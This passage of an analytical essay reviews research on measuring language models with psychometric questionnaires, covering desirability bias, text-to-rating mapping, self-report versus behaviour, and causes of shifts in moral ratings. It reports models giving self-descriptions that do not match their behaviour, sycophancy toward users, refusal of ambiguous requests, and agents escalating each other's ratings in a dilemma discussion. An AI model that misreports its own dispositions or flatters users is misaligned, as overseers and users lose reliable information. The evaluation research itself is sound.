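utility = a × θ

As before, θ is the latent position and a the discrimination, which is negative here for reverse-keyed statements. The answer depends on the difference between the two utilities:

signal = (utility of right statement − utility of left statement) ÷ √2

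P(answer ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(signal − κₖ)))

where κₖ is the threshold for answer k. Take a character at 0.5 on conscientiousness and 1.5 on extraversion, with the chores on the left, the friends on the right, and both discriminations equal to 1. The signal is 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71. If the threshold for favouring the right-hand statement is 0, the chance of doing so is 67%. A desire to look good that raises both utilities by the same amount leaves the signal unchanged.

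A real difference that raises both traits also cancels out when a respondent chooses between two statements. Estimating how high a respondent stands overall requires pairs that depend on the sum of two traits, such as a forward-keyed statement about conscientiousness against a reverse-keyed one about extraversion. But one of those statements is flattering and the other is not, so matching for desirability rules such pairs out. In the published list of 30 pairs, twelve mix the two kinds of keying, but all twelve include a statement about neuroticism, where the low end is the desirable one. All 30 pairs therefore set two desirable traits or two undesirable traits against each other.

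A character who improved on all five traits by the same amount would give nearly the same answers, and any change would come only from differences in discrimination between the statements. With Likert ratings, the instruction to fake good did raise scores on all five traits. Some of the apparent resistance to faking therefore probably arises because the questionnaire barely measures a respondent's general level, real or faked.

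The researchers checked whether forced choice preserved the characters' intended traits. Most models' scores correlated at least .50 with the targets, somewhat below the Likert results, though Likert used 60 answers and forced choice only 30. But scores that contained only relative preferences could also pass this check. Subtracting each character's average across the five traits (with neuroticism reversed) would still leave scores that correlated about .74 with the targets, given the trait correlations the researchers used to create the characters.

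### Resisting an instruction is not the same as being accurate

Even a perfect result would be limited evidence about a model's own values. The experiment compares answers under two instructions, so any distortion present under both cancels out. Suppose a model's true position is 0, but training has taught it to answer as though it were at 1. It might score 1.0 when asked to be honest and 1.1 when asked to fake. The measured faking effect would be only 0.1, even though the honest score was off by 1.0. With invented characters, researchers can compare the honest answers with a known target, but they have no such target when a model answers as itself.

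The desirability ratings also describe what people value in an adult. Companies may train an assistant to behave differently, for example by playing down any feelings, so two statements that are equally flattering to a person might not be equally flattering to an assistant. Moral statements would be even harder to match on desirability, because a statement about purity that sounds admirable to a religious conservative may sound priggish to a secular liberal.

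Forced choice has other advantages in people. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) cites research showing that graded comparisons fit measurement models better than Likert ratings do and agree slightly better with how others see the respondent. But changing the format doesn't always change the findings. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had models play fictional characters and choose among three ways of handling an emotion. When GPT-5.4 gave Likert ratings instead, the links between personality and strategy stayed largely the same.

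For moral research, desirability-matched pairs seem most useful for testing which value a model puts first, such as care or loyalty, but they are a poor way to test whether one model is more morally concerned than another.

### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Desirability may also link questionnaires that are supposed to measure different things. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) concluded that the latent structure of models' answers was largely arbitrary and very different from that of people's answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found much more structure, but it wasn't the structure the questionnaires were designed to reveal.

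They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, one item per request. The questionnaires covered personality, emotion, well-being and values, and included the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the Schwartz Values Survey and scales of authoritarianism and social dominance. For each questionnaire, they weighted each item by how strongly it reflected the main pattern in the answers, then combined the items into one score per model. They then looked for the weighted combination of the 45 scores that captured the most variation between models.

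This component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next one for 12.0%. In random data of the same size, the largest component would account for about 8%. Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 correlated with the component at more than .50 in either direction. Models from the same company could score very differently. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score, −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4.

The 47.1% refers to the questionnaire scores, not the raw answers. Each score already summarised what a questionnaire's items had in common, which favours broad tendencies over specific ones.

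To find out what the component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties without seeing any model's answers. For 289 of these items, they had a correlation between the models' answers and the component. Items that attributed more inner experience to the respondent correlated more positively with the component (a standardised coefficient of .23, with the other properties held constant), and more desirable items correlated more negatively (−.41). Roughly speaking, models that score high on the component more readily claim feelings and sensations and admit to unflattering things than models that score low.

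A second prompt, which asked the models to answer as a typical human would, supports the part about inner experience. Variance between the models fell by about 61%, and items on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy were among those where disagreement shrank most. Models seem to agree fairly well on what people feel but differ in whether they claim such feelings themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that companies train models to be agreeable and not to pass themselves off as human, but they note that this doesn't fit well with the large differences between models from the same company.

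The six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items. Acquiescence, which none of them captures, is an obvious candidate for explaining some of the rest. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, whose standard version runs from 1 (very true for me) to 4 (very false for me). If the study kept that numbering, a low number means agreement, so the models at the high end of the component were agreeing with those items too.

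This complicates the evidence that models' moral scores relate sensibly to other scores. Jung and colleagues found a negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism. Acquiescence could not explain it, but desirability easily could, since endorsing fairness and rejecting sexism both look good. A researcher comparing many models could add a questionnaire with no moral content, for instance about bodily sensations or tidy habits, and check whether the moral differences remain after controlling for the models' scores on it. Ratings of acts should be less affected by differences in the experiences models claim to have, but desirability can still affect them, since condemning cruelty also looks good.

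### Letting the model write first

Another option is to drop the rating scale from the conversation. The model answers in its own words, and a separate step turns the text into a number. This keeps any preference for certain digits or positions on a list from affecting the model's answer.

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, compared models' answers with 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as consumers with the same age, income and other characteristics. When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people had answered 4 or 5.

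The researchers then had the models write a short reply and compared it with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The probability of each rating depends on how similar the reply is to that rating's statement:

P(rating r) = (similarity to statement r − lowest similarity) ÷ sum of these differences over all five statements

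If the similarities were 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70, the probabilities would be 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%, with an average rating of 4.0. Maier and colleagues averaged the probabilities over six sets of reference statements. They also tried having the same model convert its own text into a rating. For GPT-4o, the three methods compared as follows:

| Method | Similarity to the human distribution (1 = identical) | Share of the attainable correlation across products |
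|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | .26 | 80% |
| Text, then rating by the same model | .72 | 85% |
| Text, then reference statements | .88 | 90% |

The attainable correlation is the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents, so reaching 90% of it is impressive. The match in distributions is less impressive, because Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys and acknowledge that they don't know how well the statements would work on others. The formula also creates spread by itself. In the example above, it turned one sentence into probabilities for four different ratings, so a hundred consumers who all wrote that sentence would appear to have mixed opinions.

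One of their own tests shows that a realistic distribution proves little. When Gemini received no information about the consumer, its distributions matched people's even better, at .91, but it was much worse at telling good products from bad ones. It reached only 50% of the attainable correlation, compared with 92% when it had that information.

### The error that the mapping adds

Converting text to numbers introduces a mapping error, the gap between the opinion a text expresses and the rating it receives. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) measured this error on 69 short texts about topics such as satisfaction, trust and importance, each with an expected rating from 1 to 5. Using embeddings to compare the texts with reference statements gave the exact expected rating for 67% of the texts with one embedding model and 77% with another. Claude Haiku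 4.5 gave the expected rating for 87% when it read the same texts, and GPT-4o for 83%. A single researcher set the expected ratings and considered about a fifth of them debatable, so even a good method is unlikely to match all of them.

The method's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the reference statements. In a pilot with 17 texts, it rated at most 9 correctly with formal statements such as "I am very dissatisfied", and 14 with livelier ones about being frustrated and angry. Accuracy also varied by topic. With the main embedding model, the method rated 9 of 10 texts about satisfaction correctly, but only 3 of 9 about importance.

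Vera Pichardo also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 texts, each meant to express a given rating, and compared three ways of rating them:

| Rater | Exact matches | Average error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the writer) | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Reference statements | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

The worry behind this experiment was that a model would be biased when grading its own text. GPT-4o's results were nearly the same as Claude's, so self-grading seems to have made little difference here. The errors are measured relative to the intended rating, so the language models' smaller error variance means that they were usually closer to that rating. Vera Pichardo instead interprets it as artificial precision.

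The reference statements have the smallest average error, which would be an advantage when averaging many texts. But this is partly a coincidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall average. Ratings based on the reference statements were about a point higher than Claude's for texts about ease and half a point lower for texts about importance. On a moral questionnaire, such differences would not cancel, because researchers compare the topics with one another. If the reference statements for purity were vague and those for care were vivid, the purity ratings would move towards the middle of the scale, and the model would seem to hold weaker views on purity.

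The formula also assigns a rating to every text, including refusals such as "As an AI, I don't have personal views on this", so researchers need to set refusals aside before mapping. A model that writes freely can still write whatever makes a good impression, but researchers can inspect what it writes. Several people who don't know which model or prompt produced the texts can rate a sample from each moral topic, and a researcher can then report the mapping error for each topic next to the differences the study claims to have found.

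## Do the ratings predict what a model does?

Even if a model's answers aren't biased toward one side of the scale or toward what looks good, its score might not predict what it does. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for the link between a test score and an outcome outside the test. For example, a conscientiousness questionnaire has criterion validity if high scorers hand in their work on time. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) assumed that language models pick up something like psychological traits from their training texts, and that these could influence what the models do in later tasks. Researchers have since begun to test the second assumption.

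A model's ratings can be perfectly repeatable without predicting its behavior. For example, a model might strongly agree with "I keep my answers short" every time, yet reply to every question with six paragraphs.

### A questionnaire about what models do

Most earlier tests used human personality questionnaires, so when the scores failed to predict behaviour, models might have described themselves badly, or human traits might have been the wrong terms for describing them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tried to rule out the second explanation by using 300 items about behaviours typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers.

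In 240 of the items, models rated a statement, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", from 1 to 5. About half of these items were reverse-keyed. The other 60 items described a user's message with four possible replies, and the model chose the one it would be most likely to give. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

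Contreras then looked for groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. Five such factors emerged, covering 100 of the 240 statements:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with them.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** original, confident and opinionated answers.
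- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

Their alphas ranged from .93 to .97, and the first 15 runs produced almost the same factors as the last 15. A high alpha can come from a general tendency to agree with the items, as Meyer and colleagues found, but the questionnaire is excellent by the usual standards.

To observe behaviour, Contreras used 20 everyday user messages, four for each factor, which invited the behaviour without requiring it. Each model answered every message five times, which gave 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on all five factors, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Three model judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the full set, except that no judge scored models from its own company. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

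| Factor | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so the models really did differ, but their self-ratings mostly didn't reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

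Verbosity was the partial exception, but its self-ratings still hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). They predicted slightly better how often it offered further help (.35). Models that call themselves verbose may strike people as needlessly elaborate without writing much more.

An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness. The correlation disappeared when Contreras corrected the scoring of items that ran in the opposite direction to the rest of their factor.

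### Could noisy ratings hide a real link?

If people's ratings of the answers contain a lot of error, even perfect self-ratings would correlate only weakly with them. The standard correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of people's ratings)

To estimate the reliability of people's ratings, Contreras repeatedly split the ratings of each model into two random halves, checked how well the halves agreed across models, and adjusted for each half having only half the ratings. The estimated reliability for verbosity was .31. The models' self-ratings hardly changed between the first and last 15 runs, so their reliability was about .99. The highest correlation one could expect to observe is the square root of .31 × .99, or about .56. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by .56 gives a corrected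 correlation of .71.

The correction makes little difference where the observed correlation is near zero. People's ratings of guardedness had a reliability of .62, the highest of the five, and the correction only changes the correlation from −.14 to −.18. The corrected correlations for the other three are .26 for responsiveness, .14 for boldness and −.18 for deference.

The .99 should be treated with some caution because it covers only repetition of the same items in the same format. The 60 items with four possible replies covered the same kinds of behaviour but produced an unrelated ranking of the models, with an average correlation of −.07. A model's description of itself therefore depended heavily on how the question was asked.

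The sample is also small. With 25 models, a single correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, and Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of that size would take around 50 models. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, so the one apparent success could be due to chance. The interval for boldness extends up to .47, or about .67 after correction, so a substantial link remains possible. The interval for guardedness extends only to .16, or about .2 after correction, so a strong positive link is unlikely.

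The average over all five factors is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Even after correction, the upper end would be only about .3. The study therefore gives good evidence that self-ratings are poor predictors in general, but much weaker evidence about most of the individual factors. Several of the models come from the same company, so they provide less independent information than 25 unrelated models would.

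Another limit is that only four of the 20 user messages targeted each factor, although people rated every answer on every factor. With only the targeted messages, the average correlation was .01, but the correlation rose to .35 for guardedness and fell to −.42 for responsiveness. People's ratings of responsiveness on those four messages had a reliability of about zero, so the negative correlation means little. A fairer test would use more messages aimed at each behaviour.

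### When another model judges the behaviour

Self-ratings of responsiveness correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. A researcher who had used only model judges, as many do to save money, would have concluded that the self-ratings were valid.

The difference between .53 and .18 was statistically significant (p = .042), but only in a single test without a correction for the other factors. Contreras also checked whether one shared quality could explain all three correlations. If it did, the correlation between self-ratings and people should be at least the product of the other two, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation of .18 is lower, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

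When Contreras held length, formatting and exclamation marks constant, the correlation between self-ratings and model judges rose to .67, so these features don't explain the agreement. The judges and the models under test may agree because companies' training gives them a similar idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. Agreement among several model judges would not reveal such a bias, so researchers need people to rate at least a sample of the behaviour.

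### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung and colleagues ran the most direct test of a moral questionnaire. They paired three human tests with tasks that a user might plausibly give a chatbot, and compared 16 models' scores with their behaviour:

- **Sexism:** Models completed the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, then wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men. The researchers counted stereotyped words, such as "leader" in letters for men and "warm" in letters for women.
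- **Racism:** Models completed the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, then recommended neighbourhoods in large American cities to users who said they were white or Black. The researchers measured how much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users were.
- **Morality:** Models completed the MFQ, then gave advice on 227 dilemmas. GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported the relevant foundation. In one dilemma, a boss has deliberately excluded a woman's colleagues from an event, and advising her to keep quiet about it counts as support for authority.

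The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. The correlations for the moral foundations were negative or weakly positive. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

That explanation is plausible, but the behavioural measures also have problems. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her future" counts towards the total and "his future" does not. This makes any ordinary set of letters look sexist. All 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, where 1 means no difference between the letters, and some of the variation may reflect how often a model uses pronouns.

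In the housing task, the gap between white and Black users was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, which had the largest gap. A small model might treat users equally because it knows little about the neighbourhoods. If larger models also give more acceptable answers to questions about race, differences in capability could produce the negative correlation. Whatever the cause, a low racism score on the questionnaire did not guarantee that a model would treat users equally.

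The results on morality are hard to interpret because the models behaved so similarly. The share of advice that supported authority ranged only from 23% to 34% across models, and typically varied by about 3 percentage points between runs of the same model. With 16 models, a correlation also has to reach about .50 to be significant. The study provides no evidence that MFQ scores predict moral advice, but it could easily have missed a moderate link.

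### How well do people's answers predict their behaviour?

Human self-reports, the standard for comparison, predict behaviour less well than one might expect. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the correlation between a broad personality trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds .20. People's stated intentions to do a specific thing correlate more strongly, at about .47, with whether they do it. Squaring these correlations shows that traits rarely account for more than 4% of the variation in behaviour, while intentions account for about 22%.

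A general questionnaire such as the MFQ should therefore not predict a single piece of advice very well, even in people. This explanation is weaker for Contreras's items, which name fairly specific behaviours and still reached an average of only .09.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether more specific questions predict behaviour better than a standard personality questionnaire. Eleven models answered both the questionnaire and questions about their attitudes and intentions in a particular task, then did the task. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, another measured whether the model gave in to other people's opinions (sycophancy), and a third measured how well its confidence matched its accuracy (honesty). The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across these settings.

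The personality questionnaire predicted nothing, with correlations of at most .07 in the expected direction. The specific questions did much better, but only under some conditions:

| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the correlation pooled over all the specific questions about these three tasks was .40, close to the human figure for intentions. But a model that has just answered questions about playing carefully may play carefully because those questions are still in its context and act as a weak instruction. Using separate conversations removes this influence and is closer to how people use chatbots, since a user doesn't normally begin with a questionnaire. With separate conversations, only Claude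 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link overall.

No questionnaire could have predicted the models' sycophancy, because their sycophantic behaviour in one arrangement was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (a correlation of −.02).

A fourth task measured stereotyped associations, and its results reversed the relation. Under settings where a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers on the task were more stereotyped, with correlations of −.59 within one conversation and −.66 across separate ones. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a reversal, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Anyone using the ratings as a safety check would be misled unless they knew the direction in advance.

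Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched questions to behaviour even more closely. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements as statements about the advice a model gives, then built up to 16 scenarios from each. One example in their instructions to raters pairs a statement about recommending a focus on the future with a user who can afford either larger pension contributions or a year of travel. The 25 models rated the statements and, separately, advised the users in their own words.

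All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most of them recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios on which people were divided. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the midpoint of a rating scale and an even split between two options needn't represent the same degree of impulsiveness. The rankings are better evidence, since the models that rated themselves highest on a trait were often not the ones whose advice showed most of it. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably predict advice consistent with it, and for several traits the relation was negative. The prompt forced models to choose one option in at most two sentences, so the results might differ for longer, more balanced advice.

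### Prompted differences and default differences

The main evidence that the ratings do predict behavior comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, published in a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers used prompts to give models particular personalities, which showed up in both the models' questionnaire scores and the social media posts they wrote. Across 18 models, the evidence that the questionnaire scores were reliable and valid was strongest for the larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

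This link between score and behaviour is useful to a company that wants its chatbot to sound outgoing, because the questionnaire can show whether the prompt has worked before anyone reads a thousand posts. The result is compatible with Contreras's, because Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model under different instructions, while Contreras compared different models without a persona.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two models rate their own talkativeness from 1 to 5, and people rate the talkativeness of what they write:

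| Instruction | Model A: self-rating | Model A: behaviour | Model B: self-rating | Model B: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be reserved" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| "Be talkative" | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Within each model, the self-rating predicts behaviour perfectly, because the instruction changes the self-rating and the behaviour by the same amount. Without an instruction, model B has the higher self-rating for talkativeness, but model A talks more. Someone who used these default self-ratings to choose the quieter model would choose the wrong one.

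Prompted self-ratings don't always predict behaviour either. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave their models 30 character descriptions, which made self-ratings more stable between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But the descriptions did not create a link between self-ratings and behaviour in any model that had lacked one, and for honesty the correlation fell from .53 to .38. An instruction to be extremely talkative did carry over to behaviour, perhaps because it applies directly to writing a post. The character descriptions mostly did not, perhaps because they don't specify how a character would play a card game.

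A study like Kirgis's, which compares how seriously different companies' models take cruelty, depends on how the models differ by default, without an assigned personality. Evidence from prompted personalities can show that questionnaire answers change with instructions, but it can't validate that comparison.

### A rating of an act is already a judgment

When a model rates the girl who laughs at her classmate 3 out of 4, the rating is itself a moral judgment, and a user who asked how wrong her behaviour was might get much the same answer. The rating is enough to show that the model makes this judgment under this prompt. Researchers need outside evidence only to draw conclusions about other behaviour, such as the model's advice, its refusals or its actions as an agent.

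In 2024, Nunes and colleagues made an early comparison of self-descriptions with ratings of acts by giving GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the MFQ and the moral vignettes. They emphasised contradictions between the values the models endorsed in the abstract and their ratings of concrete violations, although Jung and colleagues summarise the results as showing reasonable validity but low reliability. Models answer both instruments with a number, so the comparison could not show how either kind of rating relates to behaviour in a task. The later studies did observe behaviour, but they compared it with self-descriptions and general attitudes, so their poor results don't transfer directly to ratings of acts.

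A model's choice in a task can still differ from its rating, because the task involves other demands. Suppose a model rates hiding a car's faulty brakes from a buyer as extremely wrong. A user then pastes in two pages of notes, with the brakes mentioned halfway down, and asks for a cheerful advertisement. The model might leave the fault out because it overlooked it, or because it prioritized the cheerful tone the user asked for. In either case, the rating would fairly reflect how the model judges the act when someone describes it plainly, but it would be a poor predictor of what the model does.

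Researchers could test whether ratings predict behaviour by asking a model to rate several dozen acts and giving it a few realistic tasks for each. The ratings and the tasks should be in separate conversations, without personas, and people should check at least a sample of the behaviour. If the ratings predict behaviour, a model that rates hiding faulty brakes as worse than hiding a scratched door should omit the brakes from a car advertisement less often than the scratch. This design compares acts within one model, so it avoids the shortage of models that limited Contreras. Researchers would still need many models to find out whether the ratings predict which of two models behaves better.

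## When does a change in ratings show a change in moral judgment?

A model can change its rating of an act without changing its judgment of the act. Some studies report that discussion with other models, further training or an emotional word in the prompt has shifted a model's moral judgment. These studies often infer the shift from a change in average ratings, but at least five things can change an average.

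The act may really seem more or less wrong to the model, which is a change in latent position. The model may lean more towards one side of the scale whatever the item says. It may start to use "very wrong" at a lower degree of wrongness, which moves a threshold. Its judgments may vary more from one answer to the next. Or it may decline to rate some of the acts, so that the average covers a different set. The first four fit into one formula:

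P(rating > k) = F((keying × position + bias − τₖ) ÷ spread)

Here F is the cumulative normal distribution, τₖ is the threshold above rating k, and keying is again +1 or −1.

### One average, several causes

Suppose a model rates the wrongness of an act from 1 to 5. The thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the latent position is 1, the spread is 0.5, and there is no bias. The first row of the table shows the resulting ratings, and each later row changes one thing:

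| Change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Ratings at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 4.00 | 16% |
| Position falls to 0.67 | 0% | 1% | 36% | 58% | 5% | 3.67 | 5% |
| Spread rises to 2 | 11% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 40% | 3.67 | 51% |
| Thresholds move halfway to 0 | 0% | 1% | 6% | 24% | 69% | 4.62 | 69% |

The second and third rows have the same average. In the second, the model judges the act less wrong. In the third, it judges the act exactly as wrong as before, but its judgments vary more, and those above the top of the scale are recorded as the top rating, which lowers the average. The two cases differ in the share of ratings at the ends of the scale, but a researcher who looked only at the averages would report the same shift in both.

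In any cumulative link model, a change of position has the same effect on ratings as an equal shift of all the thresholds in the opposite direction, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which occurred. Raising every threshold by 0.33 or adding a bias of −0.33 produces exactly the second row.

The third and fourth rows both have many more ratings at the ends of the scale, but the two causes affect the average differently. Extra spread moves it towards the middle of the scale, while thresholds bunched around the middle move it away. Repeated answers also help distinguish the two causes. If the extra spread comes from variation between runs, about two thirds of all sets of ten answers would include both a 1 and a 5, whereas hardly any would with bunched thresholds.

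Refusals can change a model's average rating even when its individual ratings stay the same. A model that rates ten acts 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 has an average of 4.0. If a new prompt leads it to refuse to rate the three worst acts, which it had rated 5, the average of the other seven is 3.57. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the acts the model rated under both prompts.

### Control items and anchoring vignettes

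To separate position from bias and thresholds, a researcher needs other items that these explanations would affect differently. The simplest addition is to ask the question in reverse. Suppose that under a new prompt, ratings of how acceptable an act is rise by 0.6, and ratings of how unacceptable it is, collected in separate conversations, rise by 0.2. If the two questions mirror each other, the formulas for trait and bias give

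change in position = (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2

change in bias = (0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.4

Two thirds of the apparent shift would be a lean towards high numbers.

Non-moral controls are ratings of things that the new prompt should not affect, such as how expensive a coat is or how loud a party was. If these rise as much as the moral ratings, the model has probably changed how it uses the scale.

Survey researchers devised anchoring vignettes to compare groups that use a scale differently. The vignettes are short descriptions of fixed cases that every respondent rates along with the item of interest. For wrongness, the anchors might be returning a library book a day late and reading a partner's private messages. Suppose a model rates these 1 and 3, and rates the girl who laughs at her classmate 2. Under a new prompt, it rates the anchors 2 and 4 and the girl 3. Her rating has risen by a point but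 is still halfway between the anchors, so there is no evidence that the model now judges her behaviour more harshly relative to the other acts. If the anchors had stayed at 1 and 3 while her rating rose to 4, the model would have rated her behaviour as worse than reading the private messages, which an equal shift in the thresholds could not explain.

The method assumes that the model applies the same thresholds to the anchors and to the other acts, and that the new prompt doesn't change its judgment of the anchors. The second assumption is hard to guarantee. A prompt that made a model stricter about everything would also raise its ratings of the anchors, and the researcher would mistake a real change in judgment for a change in thresholds. Anchoring vignettes can therefore show that a model's view of one kind of act has changed relative to others, but not that the model has become stricter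 or more lenient in general. Non-moral controls, such as ratings of how expensive a coat is, help with that because stricter moral judgment shouldn't affect them.

For a study in which acceptability ratings rise, the explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Acceptability of the act | Unacceptability of the act | Acceptability of the anchors | Non-moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
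| The act seems more acceptable | Up | Down | Same | Same |
| Lean towards high numbers | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Looser use of the word "acceptable" | Up | Same or down | Up | Same |
| Larger spread | Towards the middle | Towards the middle | Towards the middle | Towards the middle |

### When models discuss a dilemma

In some experiments, people become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several after a group discussion. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, looked for the same effect in six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three Qwen models. They call it utilitarian to approve of breaking a moral rule for the best overall outcome.

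In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and ended every contribution with a rating. Each copy then wrote a private reflection with a final rating.

A cumulative link mixed model gave a coefficient of 0.31 for groups across all the main dilemmas. For personal dilemmas, in which someone does the harm directly, such as by pushing a person to their death, the coefficient was 0.594. That multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^0.594, or 1.81, so if a quarter of solo ratings were above some point on the scale, about 38% of group ratings would be. Impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that diverts the harm, showed no significant change.

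Refusals can't explain this, because only 289 of the 51,090 ratings were invalid. A general lean towards high numbers is also unlikely, because it should have raised the ratings of the impersonal dilemmas too, which in effect served as control items. If both kinds of dilemma contributed equally to the overall coefficient of 0.31, the coefficient for impersonal ones would be about 0.03, so the difference between the two kinds looks real.

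Keshmirian and colleagues also planned a more direct control. In their methods, they mention non-moral scenarios as a baseline for "generic response preferences". However, their regression formulas include no term for these scenarios, and they do not report in their main results whether discussion changed the ratings of these scenarios.

The models also answered the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale alone and in groups, and the results are further evidence against a lean towards agreement. Half of the scale covers instrumental harm, meaning harm to some people as a means of helping more. The other half covers impartial beneficence, meaning equal concern for strangers and family. Agreement counts as utilitarian on both halves, so a model that simply agreed more would score higher on both. In the table of results, agreement with instrumental harm rose in five of the six models, while agreement with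 impartial beneficence fell in five. The paper's text contradicts the table by reporting an increase in impartial beneficence over all models. If the signs in the table are correct, the models responded to what the statements meant.

A pull towards the middle of the scale is harder to rule out. Average solo ratings of personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the neutral 4, so anything that made ratings more moderate or more variable would have raised them. With evenly spaced thresholds, an average of 2.5 would rise to about 2.75 if the spread increased from 0.5 to 2, while ratings already near 4 would hardly change. The regression assumes equal spread in both conditions, so this would appear as a rise in acceptability. One check is whether ratings fell after discussion for dilemmas that models had rated above 4 when alone.

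In one published discussion, the ratings moved well past the middle of the scale. In the dilemma, a parent in wartime must hand over one of two children for lethal experiments or lose both. The two agents' ratings went from 2 and 3 in the first round to 6 and 6 in the last, and their private ratings were 7 and 6. But their arguments changed much less than their ratings. The agents kept returning to what they called moral resilience, and several times one of them suggested that the scores might "still underestimate the complexity" of the case and should be higher. Complexity is a poor reason for a 6, because it supports an uncertain rating near 4. This transcript may not be typical, but it looks more like two agents raising each other's ratings than like a change in moral judgment.

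Keshmirian and colleagues had 112 people judge how utilitarian a sample of the arguments were, and these judgments correlated .58 with the models' ratings. The ratings and arguments are therefore related across the sample, but the correlation doesn't show that discussion changed both by the same amount.

Agents in the same discussion read each other's arguments and ratings, so their ratings are not independent. The mixed model includes effects for dilemmas and repetitions but none for discussions or agents, which makes its standard errors too small. Assuming each agent contributed one final rating, counting the three agents in a triad as a single respondent would increase the standard error by a factor of at most √3. For personal dilemmas, the estimate would still be at least 6.8 standard errors from zero, instead of 11.7.

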